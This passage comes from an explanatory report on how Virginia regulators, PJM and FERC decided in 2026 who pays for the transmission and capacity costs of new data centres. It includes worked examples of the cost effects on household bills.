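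Technology companies said the commission was moving too fast. Microsoft's lawyer pointed out that Pennsylvania had spent more than a year developing its rules for large customers, while Virginia's case would last only three months. A witness for Amazon warned of "an overcorrection or an overprotection" if the state added another charge before GS-5 took effect.

Amazon and Google wanted companies to have the option of paying for their own connections, and Amazon wanted those that paid to move ahead in the queue. This could suit a developer that values speed, but it gives other customers weak protection, because a company would have little reason to volunteer if it could get the same connection at the same time and let everyone share the cost.

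Dominion took a position between the two sides, saying it might be too soon to add more rules but offering two options if the commission disagreed. It could charge each data centre for particular equipment or spread the cost across the whole GS-5 class. States Newsroom's *SCC orders Dominion to develop tariff to assign more transmission costs* (2026) reported that the company had argued that data centres should bear more of the cost, while the Piedmont Environmental Council described the order as a defeat for Dominion. Dominion's two options help explain how both descriptions could arise.

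### What the July 2026 order requires

The commission decided that a new or expanding large customer must make a contribution in aid of construction for its "direct connect" facilities, the substations and lines that link it to the main transmission network. The requirement applies only if Dominion would not otherwise have needed those facilities. According to TechInformed, the contribution covers the construction cost that remains after Dominion subtracts the transmission charges it expects the customer to pay.

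This revenue is subtracted because a data centre also pays ordinary transmission rates, which include the cost of connections that Dominion built for earlier customers. Without the subtraction, a new data centre would pay the full cost of its own connection and a share of everyone else's.

The size of the contribution depends heavily on how much revenue Dominion subtracts. Dominion estimates that its full pipeline of data centres could require about 230 substations costing $6 billion to $12 billion, or $26 million to $52 million each. Suppose the 100 MW data centre needs a $40 million connection. Dominion bills it for 85 MW at an assumed transmission rate of $60,000 per megawatt a year, or $5.1 million a year.

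| Years of revenue subtracted | Revenue | Upfront contribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $40.0 million |
| 3 | $15.3 million | $24.7 million |
| 5 | $25.5 million | $14.5 million |
| 8 | $40.8 million | $0 |

(The assumed rate is roughly what Dominion would collect per megawatt if it spread $1.5 billion a year across its zone's summer peak. The example ignores the growth period, interest, tax and upkeep.)

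If Dominion subtracted revenue for the whole 14-year contract, this data centre would owe nothing up front. A 300 MW site with the same $40 million connection would pay about $15.3 million a year in transmission charges, enough to cover the cost of the connection in less than three years. Many of the largest data centres could therefore owe little or nothing up front, unless their connections were much more expensive or Dominion counted only a short period of revenue.

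Money that pays for a data centre's own connection cannot also pay for the rest of the grid. The 100 MW customer would pay $25.5 million in transmission charges over five years. If Dominion subtracts all of that from the connection cost when it sets the customer's upfront contribution, the customer in effect contributes nothing towards shared lines during those years. Subtracting only part of it would protect other customers better.

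The GS-5 minimum payments make this calculation safer because a data centre owes at least 85% of the transmission charge for its reserved power, even if it uses less than expected. Without that minimum, Dominion might subtract revenue it never receives.

The July order also changed how Dominion shares the rest of its transmission costs. The method still uses demand at the 12 monthly peaks, but now accounts for large customers' forecast growth and 85% minimum payments. This helps address the problem that fast-growing data centres pay based on their past demand, which was smaller. Utility Dive reported that the adjustment for minimum payments lowered households' allocation factor by up to 2.84% and raised the GS-4 class's factor by up to 4.33%.

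### The governor's savings claim

Spanberger said the order was projected to save Virginians "hundreds of millions of dollars" and would make data centres pay "the full cost" of the transmission infrastructure they require. TechInformed reported that her office did not publish a calculation for the savings. According to FOX 5 DC's *Virginia orders data centers to pay for new transmission infrastructure*, her office's announcement did not specify which current and future projects the order would affect.

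The order does save households some money immediately. Dominion had first expected the transmission rider to rise by $2.90 a month for a home using 1,000 kWh, but the approved increase is 94 cents. The $1.96 monthly difference would be worth about $66 million a year if all 2.8 million of Dominion's customers were such homes. The true figure is lower because some customers are businesses and the average home uses less than 1,000 kWh.

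Most of this saving came before the new rules on direct connections. Dominion had already lowered its estimate to 94 cents in June, according to States Newsroom's *SCC considers making data centers shoulder more of the cost of transmission* (2026). The company cited the GS-5 minimum payments approved the previous November and new calculations for customers returning from competing suppliers.

The savings from direct connections will come later and could be much larger. If data centres had paid upfront for the full $2.8 billion of lines that staff linked to particular sites, households would have avoided about $1.5 billion in construction costs, based on their 55% share of Dominion's transmission costs. Savings of "hundreds of millions" are therefore plausible over many years, if Virginia keeps building at this pace and Dominion does not subtract too much revenue, but they are not believable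 for the next year.

The claim that data centres will pay the full cost is harder to defend, because the order does not apply to lines the commission has already approved, such as the Germanna line in Culpeper County. It also postpones a decision on the cost of larger upgrades.

### Lines that serve more than one data centre

A new data centre can overload lines many miles away. The commission acknowledged that its policy on direct connections might not cover all the resulting costs, and said it could consider them in its next case. One example it mentioned was Valley Link, a planned 115-mile, 765-kilovolt line from the Lynchburg area to Culpeper that would carry more power towards northern Virginia.

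The but-for test works poorly for a line like this. Suppose ten data centres together make a new line necessary, but the grid would still need it if any one of them had not been built. No single data centre is then the but-for cause. Charging the last one to arrive would also be unfair, because the other nine used up the spare capacity.

The commission is considering whether to extend direct payments to these costs or assign some of them to the whole GS-5 class. Charging the class avoids the need to identify a single responsible company. But data centres that chose sites with plenty of spare grid capacity would then help pay for lines needed by those that did not, which weakens the incentive to choose such sites.

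Michael Barber, an analyst at the Piedmont Environmental Council, told Utility Dive that the order was a "huge step in the right direction" and that the commission had probably gone as far as it could in 90 days. In the council's *The Virginia State Corporation Commission takes important first step* (2026), its president, Chris Miller, said the order did not settle who would pay for billions of dollars of other transmission projects or for the gas plants Dominion plans to build.

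The group also points out that the order does not address the higher cost of securing power for the hottest and coldest days. The Virginia commission has limited powers over transmission. It says federal regulation restricts its ability to review utilities' profits from transmission lines, according to Aton (2026) in *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers*.

Dominion had 90 days, until 29 October 2026, to propose a detailed policy. The company and commission staff had to define which facilities count as direct connections, which could shift large costs between data centres and everyone else. A Dominion spokesman said the filing would add "even more protections" for households, whose existing protections he called some of the strongest in the country. Microsoft was keeping open the option to challenge the order and had until November to appeal, according to DiGangi (2026) in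 *Microsoft ‘preserving its ability’ to challenge data center transmission costs decision*.

### Taxes and the legislature

Virginia's lawmakers kept the sales tax exemption for data centres in 2026, after what Aton calls a "bruising fight" over it, but agreed to a temporary tax on the centres' energy use. Governor Spanberger signed the tax into law, and her office describes it as the first of its kind in Virginia.

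The tax makes data centres pay more to the state, but it does not change how Dominion or PJM divides its costs. It would lower household electricity bills only if lawmakers used the money for that purpose, or if it led data centres to use less power. The exemption, by contrast, encourages data centres to build in Virginia by lowering their costs.

Senator Russet Perry, a Democrat from Loudoun County, sponsored a bill directing the commission to examine how data centres could pay for power lines that serve only them, but it failed in the House. Perry then testified for the but-for test at the commission's July hearing, and a group of Democratic lawmakers wrote in support of the governor's position.

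A draft bill before the Virginia General Assembly (2026) in February used the same 25 MW threshold as GS-5 but had no load-factor test. It treated the cost of changes to local equipment as a transmission cost if a transmission project made them necessary. That definition could cover the substation changes whose cost JLARC had been unable to estimate.

Members of both parties say they will keep pressing the industry. The Data Center Coalition says its members are committed to paying the full cost of their energy. After the July order, it called the commission the "proper entity to allocate costs in a fair manner" and said households' share of transmission costs was already falling.

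The coalition shares one interest with households, which is keeping Dominion's profits down, because data centres also pay for them. In the 2025 rate case, the coalition's witness recommended an allowed profit margin of 8.9%, compared with the 9.25% to 9.5% proposed by the attorney general's consumer office and the 10.4% Dominion wanted. Data centres' and households' interests diverge when regulators decide how much of the total bill each group will pay.

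## What have PJM and the federal government done about who pays?

PJM and the federal government have backed several plans to make data centres pay for the power plants they need, but by early December 2026 none had lowered a household bill. FERC suspended PJM's backstop procurement, a one-time purchase of new capacity, and rejected most of a plan to cut new data centres' power first in a shortage. Technology companies made a pledge at the White House, but it did not change PJM's rules. The temporary price collar has so far helped households more than any of these measures.

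### Where a state's authority ends

A data centre is a retail customer, so its state decides its rates, but its demand also raises the wholesale price of capacity, which the federal regulator, FERC, oversees. Ohio can set terms for a data centre near Columbus, but it cannot undo the effect of one in Virginia on that price.

PJM can change how it buys capacity, but it cannot bill a data centre. It charges load-serving entities, the companies that supply electricity to users. These are mainly competing suppliers and the winners of default-service auctions in Ohio, and Dominion in much of Virginia. If PJM charges a supplier $10 million because of one data centre, state rules and private contracts determine whether the data centre pays or the supplier's other customers share the cost.

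The market monitor filed a complaint asking FERC to establish that PJM could refuse large loads. FERC denied it, according to RTO Insider. FERC said it was already "considering and adjudicating" the issues in other cases, and it expected PJM to file plans for a backstop and for cutting large loads' power use when the grid was under strain. FERC later suspended and largely rejected those plans.

### From the White House statement to PJM's filing

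In January 2026 the White House and the governors of all 13 PJM states issued a joint statement of principles. They asked PJM to hold an emergency power auction and speed up the development of reliable power plants, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026).

PJM's board announced its own plan on 16 January in the *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026). PJM's rules already allowed a backstop purchase after three consecutive capacity auctions fell short. Only one had by then, but the board decided not to wait. It noted that many projects with signed grid-connection agreements were not moving quickly to construction, even though capacity prices were high. It also said PJM should not become a permanent buyer of long-term capacity.

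PJM's members argued over the design for the following months. More than two-thirds of them, weighted by sector, supported a version that let buyers choose whether to take part. The board rejected it in July because voluntary buyers might not purchase enough to fill the gap, according to a second letter also titled PJM's *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026).

The voluntary version would have been safer for household bills because only companies that signed up would have paid, although each data-centre company would have had a reason to let others buy the new capacity. The board's mandatory version makes the purchase more certain, but it could also charge customers who did not create the need for that capacity.

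PJM filed the plan with FERC on 31 July. The plan set the initial target at 6,831 MW, the shortfall in the 2028/2029 auction. Meanwhile, Charles River Associates, the consultancy that also reviews PJM's forecasts, would match large customers with developers to sign private contracts, which would leave PJM with less to buy.

### What the contracts would look like

A developer would commit to supply capacity until May 2043 at the price it offered. The average price across all contracts could not exceed $555 per megawatt-day, but the price of a single contract could. PJM would choose the projects that could start earliest, then the cheapest, according to its *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026).

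The new plants would also have to sell their capacity in the regular capacity auction, offering it at $0 to make sure it sold. A backstop payment would then make up the difference between the auction price and the contract price, an arrangement called a contract for differences. The table shows how this would work for a plant with a $555 contract.

| Regular auction price per megawatt-day | Backstop payment | Plant receives |
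|---|---|---|
| $200 | $355 from customers | $555 |
| $325 | $230 from customers | $555 |
| $600 | $45 back to customers | $555 |

The main advantage of the backstop is that PJM could pay new plants more without paying every old plant the same price. At the current auction price of $325, backstop payments for 6,831 MW would cost at most about $570 million a year. In PJM's simulation of the 2028/2029 auction without the price collar, every plant received about $555 and the total cost rose by $13.3 billion.

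However, developers may hold back from the regular auction in the hope of being paid more in a later backstop purchase. To prevent this, the board has promised that this purchase is a transitional measure, but developers may doubt that promise if the shortage continues.

The plants may also open too late for the shortage that prompted the purchase. The July plan accepted projects that would open as late as 1 June 2032, four years after the 2028/2029 delivery year begins. A plant opening then would have an 11-year contract instead of a 15-year one, because all contracts end on the same date.

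A developer that missed its start date would owe 20% of its contract price for each year of delay, and would lose the contract after three years. For 100 MW of capacity at $555 per megawatt-day, the penalty would be about $4 million a year, and the developer would have to post about $12 million in collateral. A gas plant credited with 100 MW of capacity could cost about $380 million to build, at the recent estimate of $3,000 per kilowatt. The penalty is small by comparison and may not make a struggling developer finish.

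### How the cost could reach households

No data centre would have to sign a backstop contract. Developers would make their commitments through PJM, which would divide the payments among its zones and then among the load-serving entities in each zone. Under the July plan, a zone's share would depend on its expected demand growth between 2026 and 2028 and would stay fixed for 15 years.

The local utility would then report which customers had caused the need for the new capacity, following any directions from its state commission. If the utility did not do so, PJM would spread the cost over everyone in the zone according to their electricity use at peak demand. PJM warned that without state rules it was "unclear to which customers those costs would be assigned".

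Suppose a zone with a peak of 12,000 MW has to pay for 1,000 MW of backstop capacity at $555 per MW-day. With the regular auction price at $325, the backstop payments come to $84 million a year. Households pay none of this if the new data centres cover it all, but if the zone has no rule on who pays and everyone shares the cost, a home that draws 2 kW at the peak pays about $1.17 a month. That home would pay about $1.80 a month if the auction price were $200.

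These amounts are small next to the June 2025 increase, but they could last until 2043. Because a zone's share is fixed, if half of its expected data centres never open, either the rest would have to pay twice as much per megawatt or other customers would have to make up the difference.

Households would also pay in other ways. The new plants would receive the regular auction price as well as the backstop payment, and all customers share the cost of the regular auction. At $325, buying 6,831 MW more in that auction would cost about $810 million a year, or roughly 80 cents a month for the same home. In return, the region would have its required reserves. If a supplier went bankrupt and failed to pay its backstop charges, the other suppliers paying for the procurement would have to cover them.

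The new plants might not lower the auction price. In the 2026/2027 auction, PJM bought 139 MW more than it needed, and the price still reached the cap. Filling the gap exactly could therefore make blackouts less likely without making capacity cheaper. The Department of Energy says the procurement would lower costs by making large users pay for new plants, but this depends on the states assigning the cost to those users.

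Ohio and Virginia would need different rules. Most Ohio data centres buy electricity from competing suppliers, so if the state commission assigned the backstop cost to data centres, their suppliers could pass it on through their contracts. AEP Ohio's existing tariff would not collect it, because that tariff covers only delivery. In Virginia, the commission would have to decide how to recover the cost through Dominion's rates. The minimum generation payment for Dominion's largest customers excludes capacity bought through PJM, so it would not automatically cover backstop charges.

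PJM told FERC that the plan relied on each state to decide "which retail loads" should pay, Utility Dive reported. PJM's board wrote that "state action will be essential".

### FERC's order and the revised plan

On 29 September 2026, the day before bidding was due to open, FERC accepted the backstop proposal but suspended it for five months. It ordered a hearing, based on written arguments, on how PJM would divide the cost, how much collateral suppliers would have to provide and what a utility would owe if it left PJM. Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's publication, reports that FERC encouraged PJM to avoid the hearing by filing a new proposal that addressed FERC's concerns. PJM postponed the purchase, and FERC's chair called the situation a "mess", according to Howland.

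The Department of Energy supported FERC's call for changes. In a rare filing, it argued that PJM should track whether each large project opens or "is delayed, reduced, or cancelled" (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). PJM could then help assign the cost of new plants to the customers responsible for them. This would address a weakness of the July plan, which fixed each zone's share in advance using a forecast.

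PJM filed a revised proposal on 29 October. The next table compares PJM's July design with the revision as summarised in PJM Inside Lines.

| Term | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bidding opens | 30 September 2026 | 1 March 2027 |
| Results | By 2 December 2026 | 10 May 2027 |
| Target | 6,831 MW, minus new private supply | Recalculated shortfall, minus new private supply |
| Basis for each zone's share | Forecast growth in demand from 2026 to 2028 | Growth in firm large loads from the actual 2026 summer peak to the 2028/2029 forecast |
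| Collateral from load-serving entities | $1.5 million per MW | A lower uniform rate |
| Opt-out for some municipal utilities and cooperatives | Yes, with the support of the governor, the regulator and the large customer | No |
| Length and price | Up to 15 years, average of up to $555 | The same |

The new way of dividing the cost is better aimed at data centres. Growth in ordinary demand, such as from new homes, would no longer add to a zone's share, and measuring growth from actual demand in 2026 removes one of the two forecasts. But the later figure is still a forecast, and PJM would charge load-serving entities rather than data centres, so states would have to decide who ultimately pays.

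The revised plan needs FERC's approval before bidding can open in March. The delay may let PJM buy much less, because utilities have since lowered their forecasts. It also means PJM will hold the 2029/2030 capacity auction, due on 9 December, before it knows how much new capacity the backstop will bring.

### Connect and manage

PJM's other plan would have let new data centres connect without bringing new power supply, but required them to be the first to cut their use in a shortage. PJM called this "connect and manage" in January and renamed it the Interim Resource Adequacy Service in July.

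The January version covered new loads of at least 50 MW, double the threshold in AEP Ohio's and Dominion's tariffs. New data centres would have to switch to backup generators or reduce their use before PJM called on customers who are paid to cut their demand in emergencies. The board expected this to happen rarely, for a limited number of hours a year. A data centre could avoid these cuts by bringing enough new generation to offset its demand, and PJM would offer those power plants a faster route to a grid connection.

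Even rare cuts could be difficult for some sites. Virginia limits diesel generators, so whether a data centre there could keep running would depend partly on whether regulators counted a regional power shortage as an emergency.

The board changed its mind about whether these data centres should still count in the capacity auction. In January it wanted to keep them in, because the shortage was so large that leaving them out would probably not lower the price. It said leaving them out would also let the data centres avoid paying for capacity, so existing customers would have to cover their share.

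The figures for 2028/2029 support this argument. If PJM had left 5,000 MW of data centres out of its forecast peak, it would have needed about 4,700 MW less capacity. It would still have been more than 2,000 MW short, so the price would have stayed at the cap and the total cost would have been the same. Fewer customers would have shared that cost, so a home that draws 2 kW at the peak would have paid about 60 cents a month more.

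In July the board nevertheless decided to exclude new large loads above the level already in the 2028/2029 forecast, starting with the next auction. They would count again once they had brought enough new capacity. The board now argued that existing customers should not pay higher capacity costs because of data centres that brought no supply. The change would have done little for bills while the price stayed at the cap, but it would have made supply more secure for everyone else and given some protection from higher prices after the collar ends.

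The July plan also required utilities to compensate data centres for cutting their use, at a rate approved by FERC. State authorities would have decided which data centres qualified and which customers funded the payments, so households could have paid data centres to cut their use during shortages that those data centres had helped to cause.

FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October. It accepted PJM's definition of a large load and a registry in which utilities would list such customers, according to Troutman Energy Report. It said it rejected the other parts because they appeared to be outside its jurisdiction or because PJM had not shown them to be reasonable and free of undue discrimination. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) similarly reported that FERC thought the curtailment rules intruded on the states' authority.

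PJM had anticipated the problem with jurisdiction. Its board acknowledged in January that PJM could not order individual retail customers to cut their use, so it wanted local utilities to give those orders instead. But PJM would still have required those utilities to give certain retail customers less reliable service.

The concern about discrimination is similar to the manufacturers' complaint about Ohio's tariff. Two data centres might use the same amount of power at the same time, yet only the newer one would lose it in a shortage. PJM argues that the older one was part of the system before supply ran short. This is a reasonable basis for treating them differently if new data centres are the main reason for the shortage, but both sites put the same strain on the grid during an emergency.

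States could adopt similar rules themselves, since FERC objected partly on the grounds that the decision was theirs. But each state has a reason to wait for the others, because a state that acted alone might lose investment to its neighbours, while the whole region would share the benefit of a more reliable grid.

### FERC's orders on large loads

FERC has also told PJM and other grid operators to "show cause", which means they must defend their existing rules or propose better ones. PJM's case concerns how large loads connect to the transmission network and the rates and terms for serving them.

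Consumer advocates from five states complained in July that FERC's order for PJM did not address who pays for network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). These upgrades are improvements to the shared grid, such as a stronger line many miles from the data centre that made it necessary.

The omission matters because these are the costs states have the most trouble with. Virginia's July 2026 order makes data centres contribute to the cost of their own connections but leaves larger upgrades for a later case. Even if Virginia solved that problem for Dominion's customers, it could not change the share of a regional line's cost that PJM charges to Maryland or Ohio.

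FERC could still deal with these costs elsewhere. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel has a separate complaint pending at FERC about how PJM divides the cost of more than $22 billion of transmission projects. Splitting the issues between cases may be sensible, since it is much easier to identify who needs a new substation than who needs a 100-mile line. But FERC could then approve faster connections for data centres before it decides who pays for the transmission lines that support them.

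In its November response, PJM proposed studying large loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other grid operators put more emphasis on flexible demand, rules for bringing new capacity and clearer information about costs.

A joint study could save customers money if it shows that a new plant near a data centre would make a long power line unnecessary. It could also help PJM see sooner when it lacks enough supply for a project. But the study would not determine who should pay the costs it identifies.

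A separate FERC case covers data centres built beside power plants. FERC ordered PJM in December 2025 to write clearer rules for these sites, and in June 2026 accepted terms for three new types of transmission service while requiring further changes, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026). The rules matter for disputes like the one between Exelon and Constellation over whether such sites avoid their share of grid costs. They do not apply to the many data centres that take all their power from the grid.

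### The technology companies' pledge

Technology companies made the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House in March 2026. The Department of Energy says the pledge is meant to ensure that large users pay for the power plants and other infrastructure needed to serve them.

Paying those costs would help, especially for substations and lines that serve only one site. But it would not be enough to protect households from higher capacity prices, which is why Bowring, the market monitor's president, thinks the companies cannot keep their promise under PJM's current rules.

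In the earlier example of a tight capacity market, new data centres paid about $0.2 billion for their own capacity, but their demand raised other customers' costs by $5.4 billion. A company could pay its own bill in full and other customers would still bear nearly all of that increase.

To prevent the increase, the data centres would have to add as much supply as demand. A site that draws 300 MW at the peak adds about 282 MW to PJM's requirement. PJM rated new gas plants at 79% of their capacity in the last auction, so the site's owner would need about 357 MW of them, ready by the time the data centre opened.

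Bowring is therefore right about a company that only pays its own capacity charges. His argument is weaker for a company that brings enough new supply on time, because that could leave the capacity price almost unchanged. But PJM's rules do not require this, and the waits for turbines and grid connections make it difficult even for companies that want to do it.

The Department of Energy wants large users to be able to "build, bring, or buy" the capacity they need. Whether this protects households depends on what those users buy. A contract that gets a new plant built adds to supply, while one with an existing plant mostly changes who receives its power.

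The pledge could still influence decisions that PJM and the states leave to companies. In its July plan, PJM suggested that data centres might give up compensation for cutting their electricity use, in keeping with the pledge. But a voluntary promise is weak protection against costs that may last 15 years, particularly if a company sells a site or changes its plans. The pledge also does not cover developers that never signed it.

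### A separate auction for data centres

The market monitor's June 2026 plan would replace this voluntary promise with a requirement. New data centres without their own supply would have to buy it in a separate auction, under 15-year contracts, or accept being cut off first in a shortage. Households and other existing customers would stay in the regular auction, where new data centres could no longer raise the price.

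PJM's backstop also offers contracts of up to 15 years, but the monitor's plan would tie data centres more closely to the plants built for them. In the backstop, PJM buys the capacity first and relies on states to pass the cost to data centres. In the monitor's separate auction, data centres' demand would determine how much new capacity was bought, and they would pay for it from the start. A 15-year commitment would also outlast Dominion's 14-year contracts and AEP Ohio's initial contracts, which run for up to 12 years.

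If capacity in the separate auction cost $555 per megawatt-day, a 300 MW site would pay about $57 million a year, compared with $33 million at the regular price of $325. The extra $24 million is about 1 cent for each kilowatt-hour the site uses. Large technology companies could probably afford that, but it might drive away operators with smaller profits.

PJM's January argument against removing data centres from the auction applies only partly to this plan. The board worried that data centres would avoid capacity costs altogether, but in a separate auction they would pay the full price of new supply. However, if too few data centres leave the regular auction to end the shortage, the price for households will stay at the cap.

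A separate auction would not make turbines or grid connections available any sooner, so some data centres would have to wait for new supply or accept interruptions. PJM's market monitor considers this better than letting them use reserves that other customers paid for. But PJM's board wrote in January that it did not support approaches that "seek to limit or eliminate this growth", and federal and state officials also want large loads to connect quickly.

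FERC's October order creates legal difficulties too. A capacity auction is a wholesale market, so it is more clearly within FERC's authority than a rule about which customers lose power. But PJM would still have to treat some retail customers differently based on their type and when they opened, and convince FERC that this was not undue discrimination. PJM also has no direct authority over data centres, so it would need utilities or suppliers to sign on their behalf, or states to require them to take part.

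The monitor's cut-off date of 1 June 2026 would make the plan easier to introduce because it would not disrupt existing contracts. It would also let companies that already have large campuses in northern Virginia or central Ohio pay less for capacity than new competitors.
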